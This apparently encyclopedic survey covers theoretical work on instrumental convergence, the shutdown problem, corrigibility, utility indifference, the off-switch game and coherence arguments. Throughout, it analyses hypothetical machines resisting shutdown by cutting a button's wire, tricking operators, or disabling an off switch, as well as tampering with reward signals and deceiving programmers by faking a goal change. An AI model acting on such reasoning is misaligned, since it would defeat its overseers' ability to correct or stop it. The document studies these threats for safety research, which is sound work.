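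Turner has since distanced himself from the focus on optimal policies. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the 2021 paper to explain why he thought maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for building AI systems with the properties people want. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the optimal-policy setting "misleading as an alignment frame" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He thinks the work on retargetability explains the concern better, because it might apply to realistic agents and training.

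### What training leaves undetermined

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, looked at the goals that a trained agent might have learned. For example, a company might train a robot in a warehouse where it never encounters an off switch or the yard outside. Many reward functions assign the same rewards to everything that happened in training but different rewards to situations involving the switch or the yard. The robot's past behaviour doesn't show which of these functions it will follow.

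Now the robot has to choose between shutting down and going out to the yard, where it can stay. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can occupy repeatedly, such as the yard. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap doesn't change the training rewards. In their model, unlike in Turner and colleagues', the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

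Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the yard | Value of shutdown | Value of the yard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | Yard |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Yard |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 | Yard |

The first two rows are a pair related by a swap, and so are the last two. When the rewards are positive, one or both members of every pair favour the yard. The agent also has to be patient, because if the yard were far away and the discount factor low, the repeated rewards might not make up for the delay.

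The arithmetic changes if the rewards are negative. If they are −1 and −2, the robot loses 1 or 2 by shutting down and 10 or 20 by staying in the yard, so it prefers to shut down whichever way round they are. A robot that gets a negative reward at every step has a reason to stop as soon as it can.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation of this kind. They assume that the agent has learned a definite goal that fits its training and will pursue it competently, and that, among the goals that fit, training doesn't strongly favour those that make shutdown attractive. Clark, who defends a form of instrumental convergence, notes in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that the result is analytic rather than experimental, and that it replaces the assumption of optimality with an assumption about training.

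Whether the assumption about training is reasonable depends on how a system generalises. If the warehouse robot had learned to stop whenever a person raised a hand, it might treat an off switch as another instruction to stop. Another robot could do equally well in training by learning that stopping is a delay to avoid whenever possible. Counting the reward functions that fit the training data doesn't show which lesson a robot is more likely to learn.

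### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the use of theorems like Turner and colleagues' to argue that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. He concentrates on their 2021 results and does not dispute the mathematics.

He objects that proving an agent would avoid shutdown does not prove it would seek dominance. An agent that keeps its options open might never try to control anyone. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would partly connect the two, but they did not argue for it at length. Their definition of power is also broader than the everyday one. An agent gains POWER whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

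To apply the theorems directly to a choice between taking control and leaving people in charge, a defender would have to show that taking control really opens up all the lasting outcomes that cooperation offers, and many more. Most reward functions would then favour it. But an attempt at control might fail and get the machine destroyed, which would leave it with fewer options. Disempowering people could also remove outcomes that depend on their free cooperation. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who takes the theorems as proof that machines will seek dominance. It does not affect the result about shutdown, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on an off switch.

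In his next objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of all the futures available elsewhere, and Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

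Suppose that Dreamland, which has 98 states, replaces shutdown in the junction example, while A and B remain. With independent rewards, the agent's best lasting state is in Dreamland with probability 98/100, whereas the single shutdown state was best with probability 1/3. Yet the change may be very small from the agent's point of view, since it only replaces doing nothing with 98 slightly different versions of a trivial activity.

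Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states no longer predicts what it will do. That undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown, which also relied on the number of states.

One reply is that Dreamland wouldn't be much of a solution in practice, because a machine that counts sheep still needs electricity and could be switched off. If Dreamland had an off switch, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. But this shows only that counting states doesn't provide an easy solution, and gives no reason to trust the count.

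A better reply is that a modeller should count two states separately only if some plausible goal distinguishes between them. Many goals distinguish between the real-world alternatives to shutdown, such as winning at chess, making paperclips and curing diseases, but few distinguish between the 41st and 42nd ways of counting sheep. If all 98 states of Dreamland must have the same reward, they count as a single draw, and the probability that Dreamland is best goes back to 1/3.

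This restores the prediction about shutdown, but the prediction now depends on the modeller's view of which goals are plausible. Permuting rewards was appealing because it seemed to avoid the need for such a view. Splitting outcomes to defend the common answers to the Allais problem raised a similar difficulty. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that results relying on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

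Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuting rewards reveals little about an agent that already has particular ones. He uses the environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Each room has two main states. The agent can remain in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. Thorstad assigns the eight states rewards of (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The zeros belong to the starting point and the two entrances, which the agent soon leaves. The table shows the other five rewards and two of the permutations Thorstad considers.

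| | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual rewards | 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Go left |
| Swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | Go right |

For average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in about 19% of all permutations of the eight rewards, and it ties for best in another 9%. The agent in the first row still shuts down, because it maximises its own rewards, not permutations of them. Thorstad compares this with a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. There may be many more ways to harm her than to help her, and most permutations of the person's values would favour one of the harmful acts. But that doesn't mean a decent person is at any serious risk of choosing one.

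The theorems do not conflict with this. Turner and colleagues compared reward functions. Anyone who knows an agent's rewards can calculate its best action without counting permutations. The count matters when an observer doesn't know the rewards, or when a designer is still choosing them. Even then, it gives a probability only if the observer has some reason to treat the permutations as about equally likely. Nobody has such a reason in the old lady's case, because upbringing and moral education don't instil values at random.

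Krakovna and Kramar give the best response, because they identify rewards that could have been different without changing training performance. If the agent in Thorstad's example had never met the shutdown state or the states in the rooms during training, the data would have fitted all three rows of the table equally well, and it would be fair to ask why the agent had learned the rewards in the first row. Thorstad answers that a capable system with reasonably good training would learn enough about morality to prefer shutting itself down to disempowering humanity. That is possible, but both this view and its opposite are predictions about how learning extends to new cases, and the theorems contain no model of learning that could decide between them.

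## Incentives about being switched off or given new goals, 2015–2025

A designer who can't be sure which goals a machine has learned will want to be able to switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether any utility function would make a capable machine let itself be switched off. They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They used the off switch as a simplified model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to build it.

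### What shutdown is worth to the machine

In one model, the agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility follows the goal its makers first tried to write down. If somebody does, the agent gets a utility of c for shutting down and less for anything else, so an agent that sees someone press the button obeys. But the agent's first action can affect whether anyone presses the button.

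Suppose a factory machine will make 100 bolts if it keeps running, and its operators will press the button with probability 0.3. The machine could cut the wire to the button, which takes as long as making 10 bolts, or trick the operators into pressing the button.

| Action | Expected utility | c = 50 | c = 90 | c = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × c | 85 | 97 | 106 |
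| Cut the wire | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Trick the operators | c | 50 | 90 | 120 |

When c is 0, the machine's utility function counts only bolts. It expects 70 bolts if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it cuts the wire, so it cuts the wire. It would leave the wire alone if cutting it meant losing more than 30 bolts.

With these numbers, the machine leaves the button alone only if c is between about 67 and 100. If the machine loses just one bolt by cutting the wire, the range shrinks to between 97 and 100. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent has a reason to resist shutdown if the value is too low and to cause shutdown if it is too high. A machine that has a reason to shut down but can't reach its own button might do something harmful so that people press the button.

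In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Useful work would be an instrumental goal, provided that people switch the system off in return. They think that designers can overcome the risk of the system manipulating people into shutting it down, and that its attempts to get itself shut down could alert people to dangerous abilities.

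Choosing c carefully doesn't solve the problem for long. If c is 100 and a new order doubles the machine's expected output to 200 bolts, leaving the button alone is worth 170 and cutting the wire is worth 190. Soares and colleagues also consider penalties for deception or for blocking the button inadequate, because the machine would still have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover.

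### Utility indifference and its faults

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A clever enough system would only need to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to make the system indifferent to the threat. For the shutdown button, Soares and colleagues did this by adding a correction to the utility that the agent gets when someone presses it:

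f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, U_N is its normal utility function and U_S is the one that rewards shutting down. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. If the factory machine gets a utility of 1 for shutting down, the correction is 99 when it expects to make 100 bolts and 199 when it expects to make 200. Its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even one bolt to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is a fixed number and the machine still does best by shutting down.

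According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a successful version would also give the system an incentive to keep the switch working when it modifies itself. The correction above doesn't provide this incentive. Suppose the machine writes software for some cranes, and making them stop when someone presses the button would leave it with one fewer bolt. Its makers consider it a disaster if the cranes keep moving when they should stop, and give that outcome a U_S of −1,000.

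| Software | Utility if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes stop | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Cranes keep moving | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The machine writes the dangerous software to save one bolt. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty, since any increase in the penalty increases the correction by the same amount.

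The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. In the paper's example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives it 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

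Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix this. If the correction were based on what the agent would have got with the coin still showing tails and nobody pressing the button, that amount would be 0 and the agent would gain nothing from the arm. They expected the problem with the cranes to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

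Even a better correction would need a definition of shutting down. If a machine is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would keep parts of the machine running for days. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it created have also shut down, and treats this condition separately from the system's decision to obey.

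### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a reason to value its off switch. The robot's objective is to maximise a person's utility, but it is uncertain what that person wants. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which is true and chooses correctly.

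| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot waits, and gains 4 by doing so. This gain is again the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good, just as the drilling company learned about the oil from the survey. A working off switch is therefore an instrumental goal for this robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is the best choice for any robot that gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

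The person's choice must depend on what the action is worth. If lightning had an even chance of stopping the robot whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than it is.

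The robot therefore has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. In the next table, the person is wrong 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

When the robot is no longer uncertain, it has nothing to learn from the person. Waiting for the person to decide is then as good as the robot's own best choice if the person never makes a mistake, and worse otherwise. A designer would sometimes want a robot that doesn't wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

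A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and found the same conflict between the robot's uncertainty and the person's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

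A robot that is too confident in its estimates is hard to correct, but making it as unsure as possible makes it ineffective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more willing to wait reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

They also assumed that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another way to find out for certain, it could disable the switch, learn whether the action was good, and then decide. Ignoring any drawbacks, that would be worth 6, while waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5.

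The goals an uncertain agent considers possible also have to include what people really want. Soares and colleagues had already described a machine whose makers define its goal as people's "internal satisfaction" and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine might study people to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would be certain that satisfaction was the goal, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Likewise, if the makers of the robot in the off-switch game mistakenly exclude what the person really wants from the goals it considers possible, the robot will treat a correct decision to switch it off as an error.

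### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examined which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. He did not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. His First Theorem, which has six conditions, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. These options differ only in the probability that someone presses the button, which might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

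| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button |
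| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between lotteries it finds equally good makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. The main step of the argument uses Better Chances, since interfering makes the agent's preferred result more likely.

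The theorem would not apply to an agent with neither preference. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why such agents are hard to find among those that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. He imagines an agent that discovers facts. Among short futures, it prefers more facts to fewer, from none up to five, and it ranks long futures the same way.

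If this agent is indifferent between three facts in a short future and two in a long one, it must prefer three facts in the long future to three in the short one, and three in the short future to one in the long one. Each short future can therefore tie with at most one long future. The agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long future. In each of those cases, it could have a reason to hasten or delay shutdown.

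Interfering usually takes time or energy, which might deter the agent. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns agents patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent prefers discovering 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to discovering 5 today and 6 tomorrow. If it also prefers 5 today and 6 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, it must prefer 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow. By similar reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down than go on will give up something to be shut down. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley finds this worrying because patience also makes agents useful.

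Training could make the agent dislike interfering with the button, which would violate one of the First Theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts designers could be confident that the dislike was strong enough and covered every kind of interference.

He suggested dropping completeness instead. In the version he later developed, the agent has preferences only between futures of the same length. It prefers five facts to four if shutdown comes at the same time either way. It has no preference between a short future and a long one, however many facts each contains. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the long future if it contained one more fact.

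Such an agent has no reason to interfere just to change the time of its shutdown, and may have a reason not to. Suppose cutting the wire to the button leaves the agent with four facts instead of five if it shuts down early, and eight instead of nine if it shuts down late. Leaving the wire alone is better in both cases. To act on this, the agent still needs a rule for choosing between gambles over futures of different lengths, such as rejecting any option that is worse at every length. Without such a rule, it might cut the wire because it has no preference against doing so. Thornley's theorems don't prove that an agent will interfere if it violates one of their conditions, but it still might.

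*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with the off-switch game. It models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person but has incomplete information about what that person wants.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

People may want to change an agent's goal rather than switch it off. Omohundro argued that an agent would resist such a change because achieving a different goal would not count as success under its present one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that whether an agent resists depends on how it calculates the value of the change.

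They describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers that a bug lets it submit a command instead of a move, and that one command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, wins half its games and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it changes its goal, it finishes the current game as usual, but then stops trying and loses every later game. The table compares three ways of valuing the change.

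| Type of agent | Utility function it uses for the future | What it assumes about its later behaviour | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Makes no difference here | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | It will go on playing as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | It will follow the new goal | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it counts the high scores that it will later give itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent can always maximise its expected score by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. After that, it might act only to survive and keep receiving the scores, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent values the options equally, so it could accidentally ruin its ability to play chess. Only the realistic agent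 behaves as Omohundro predicted.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent of the realistic type won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when that is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed this condition. Even if their realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, it makes only changes that leave its later actions optimal by its original goal. It can still rewrite its code to run faster.

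If its utility function refers to the reward signal, the realistic agent could still tamper with that signal, as Omohundro's chess robot could fake its wins by changing its register. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that keeps its utility function will resist correction if its original goal was wrong. If its makers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned about their values, the agent will also have an incentive to stop learning.

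### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent's surroundings respond to what it does but not to what its goal is. People and other machines may care about both. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give cases in which an agent achieves more of its original goal by adopting another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities like a person's.)

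In their main story, a machine that wants only paperclips learns that its programmers are afraid of it and may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but once it was safe it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' welfare. Suppose the programmers would leave the original machine on with probability 0.1, in which case it would make 1,000 paperclips, and would leave the altered machine on with probability 0.9, in which case it would make 500. Under the original goal, the change is worth an expected 450 paperclips, compared with 100 for staying the same.

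Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can do better by its original utility function by changing that function, when others respond to the change. This looks paradoxical because no behaviour should score better by the original function than the behaviour that is best by it, but they count the change itself as part of the best behaviour. They expect such changes mainly when the agent expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

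The machine would rather deceive its programmers if it could. If pretending to change its goal left it free to make all 1,000 paperclips, pretending would be the better plan at any chance of success above 45%. Others will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and Miller and colleagues expect many such machines to make their goals easier to read. A machine might also plant a hidden program to restore its old goal later, but once it had the new goal, it would have a reason to find and remove that program.

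Changing its goals can also help an agent to bargain. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two agents with this preference will get nothing. An agent that wants more paperclips and expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

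An agent that approves one change to its goal may later approve another that its original goal would have ruled out. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both of their original goals. They meet a powerful machine whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. If the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared goal, both will agree. The paperclip maximiser could have guarded against this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal, but this restriction could also have made its allies trust it less.

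How much a machine changes its goal depends on the balance of power. Miller and colleagues expect a machine far stronger than everyone else to keep its goal, because it doesn't need to account for how others treat it. They also imagine many equally advanced machines competing to survive, where even a small disadvantage is fatal. If those machines couldn't agree to limit their competition, each would have to give up almost all of its original goal to influence the others.

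### The timing problem

In all these cases the agent judges a change by the goal it already has. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals, but not to preserve those goals. A chess robot that stops caring about chess will probably win fewer games, but winning is then no longer one of its goals, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. It wasn't failing before the change either, so there seems to be no time at which it was irrational.

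According to this argument, keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but that does not mean a rational agent must keep it.

The natural reply is that the robot still has the goal when it chooses whether to drop it. Miller and colleagues make this point about a machine considering a switch from paperclips to thumbtacks. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the goals by how many paperclips each will lead to. Similarly, if the chess robot expects 500 wins with its present goal and none without it, dropping the goal is an action with an expected utility of 0. A robot that maximises expected utility rejects that action for the same reason it rejects a losing move. If the robot makes a mistake, it does so when it chooses to drop the goal, even though it won't regret the choice afterwards.

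The reply depends on what it means to have a goal. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader suspected that the disagreement was only about words. The reader was worried about machines that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone with that kind of goal would avoid murder while he objected to it, and would also refuse to become a person who didn't mind killing.

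The timing problem is more convincing for agents whose goals commit them to less. If instrumental rationality requires only that an agent pursue whatever goals it has at the time, a man who loses interest in chess has done nothing irrational. Expected utility maximisation requires more when an agent has the option of changing its goals, because the agent must compare that option with the others using its present utility function.

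The argument refutes the claim that every instrumentally rational agent must protect its goals, but not Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents. To predict whether a particular machine would resist a new goal, an observer would have to know whether the machine foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour, and which utility function it uses to judge the result.

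## Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility, 2018–2025

Most predictions that a machine will protect its goals or gather resources assume that it maximises expected utility. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to become such a maximiser by removing the flaws that wasted its resources. Later writers extended his reasoning to any sufficiently capable agent, whether or not it can rewrite itself. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility must sometimes throw away things it wants.

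Bales divides the argument into three claims:

- If an agent breaks any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, others can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
- Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
- Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

If the first two claims are true, capable systems satisfy the axioms, and the theorem implies that they behave like maximisers. Bales accepts that inference but rejects all three claims as they stand. He thinks the way each one fails is instructive.

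### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to exchange any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The agent ends where it began but 3 poorer, and the trader can start again. This is called a money pump. The agent prefers making each swap to refusing it, and its loss doesn't depend on luck.

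This pump works on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trading stops once it refuses, can reason backwards from the last offer. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending with A. Since it prefers C to A, it refuses the second offer and keeps C, for which it has paid 1. It has lost nothing by its own standards, but its preferences are still cyclic. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses the general objection that an agent can escape exploitation without fixing its preferences, and argues that the objection also applies to a newer version of the pump designed to avoid it. Defenders therefore need pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

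### The missing theorem

Thornley looked up the results that writers on AI safety often cited as "coherence theorems", and objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that nobody had proved the first claim. These theorems were supposed to show that an agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

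| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the similar Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any limit on preferences |
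| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

He found the same gap in one of Omohundro's 2007 papers, which claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness and continuity.

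An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it has to take one of any two things it is offered. Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle it, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, rather than indifference. She prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of them and the album.

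She starts with A+ and knows that two offers are coming.

```
[CHOICE 1]
├─ keep A+ (egg and dollar)
└─ swap for B (album) ─── [CHOICE 2]
                          ├─ keep B (album)
                          └─ swap for A (egg alone)
```

Her preferences allow her to make both swaps, which would lose her the dollar, but they don't require it. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option worse than one she turned down earlier. After giving up A+, she would therefore refuse A and keep the album. Under this rule she can end only with A+ or B, and she doesn't consider either worse than the other.

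The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and that the agent knows the offers and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. At least one of them is not worse than X, because otherwise the agent would have foreseen this and taken X. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out Y, for being worse than X, and leaving it with Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the finding that at least one option is not.

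### The defence of money pumps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump for completeness in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Defenders of the axioms can reasonably object to Thornley's rule. At the second choice, a woman with complete preferences only has to compare the egg with the album, while a woman who follows the rule also has to remember an offer that is no longer open. Two people with the same tastes and options may therefore choose differently because of their pasts, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks rational choice depends only on future outcomes.

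The complaint carries less weight in a prediction about machines, because an AI system could keep a record of what it has refused and would gain by consulting it. The rule doesn't reintroduce completeness either. It makes the woman refuse the egg after she has given up A+, but if someone offered her a fresh choice between the egg and the album next week, she might take either. Within any one series of trades, she may look as if she had picked a utility function at the start and stuck to it, but an observer couldn't say in advance which one it would be.

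Bales is more sympathetic to the money-pump argument. He suspects it succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether the system will actually make decisions by maximising expected utility.

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Starting with C, it pays 1 for B and another 1 for A, then accepts 1 to go back to C, which leaves it 1 poorer than when it started. The last step works because an indifferent agent will swap for any bonus. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, a bonus of 1 may not be enough to make it swap.

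Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of Thornley's essay that English summaries of theorems always leave out some of the conditions. He also proved a small theorem that if an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cyclic preferences requires much less than maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and differed mainly over whether anyone had made a serious mistake and what should be called a coherence theorem.

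Bales finds the clearest failure at continuity. A person who would refuse any risk of death for an extra nine pounds would also pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether that risk was 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because each penny lowers her risk of death.

An AI system could have preferences like hers. Bales imagines one that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people affected, so that the suffering of infinitely many people is infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of that outcome. A swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 still might not get the money, because the system should consider whether £100 could do more good elsewhere, especially as the swindler is probably lying. Bales considers dropping continuity, but the resulting model may not be informative enough about behaviour. He also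 considers keeping continuity as a simplification, without claiming that exploitation arguments justify it, and thinks this option is worth taking seriously.

### Whether the repairs are worth making

Even if every money pump worked, capable systems might still be vulnerable to them. The argument for immunity is that developers work hard to make systems capable, keep the versions that perform best, and use AI to improve AI. If vulnerability to pumps makes a system less capable, these efforts should reduce that vulnerability. Bales agrees that they probably will, but he doubts that they will eliminate it.

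Company boards are one of his reasons. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company's board can have circular preferences even when each director's ranking is consistent. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, so either few people manage to exploit these circular preferences or voting has advantages that make up for them. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, possibly because more intelligent creatures have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He treats both points as suggestive rather than decisive.

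His main argument is that repairing a flaw can cost more than it saves. Like Bostrom, he thinks that a flaw matters little if nobody is likely to exploit it. If there is a 1% chance that a trader will extract 3 from an agent, the expected loss is 0.03, and a repair that costs more than that is a waste. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent against lies, threats or traders who know the market better. Teaching the system about finance might be a better use of the same effort.

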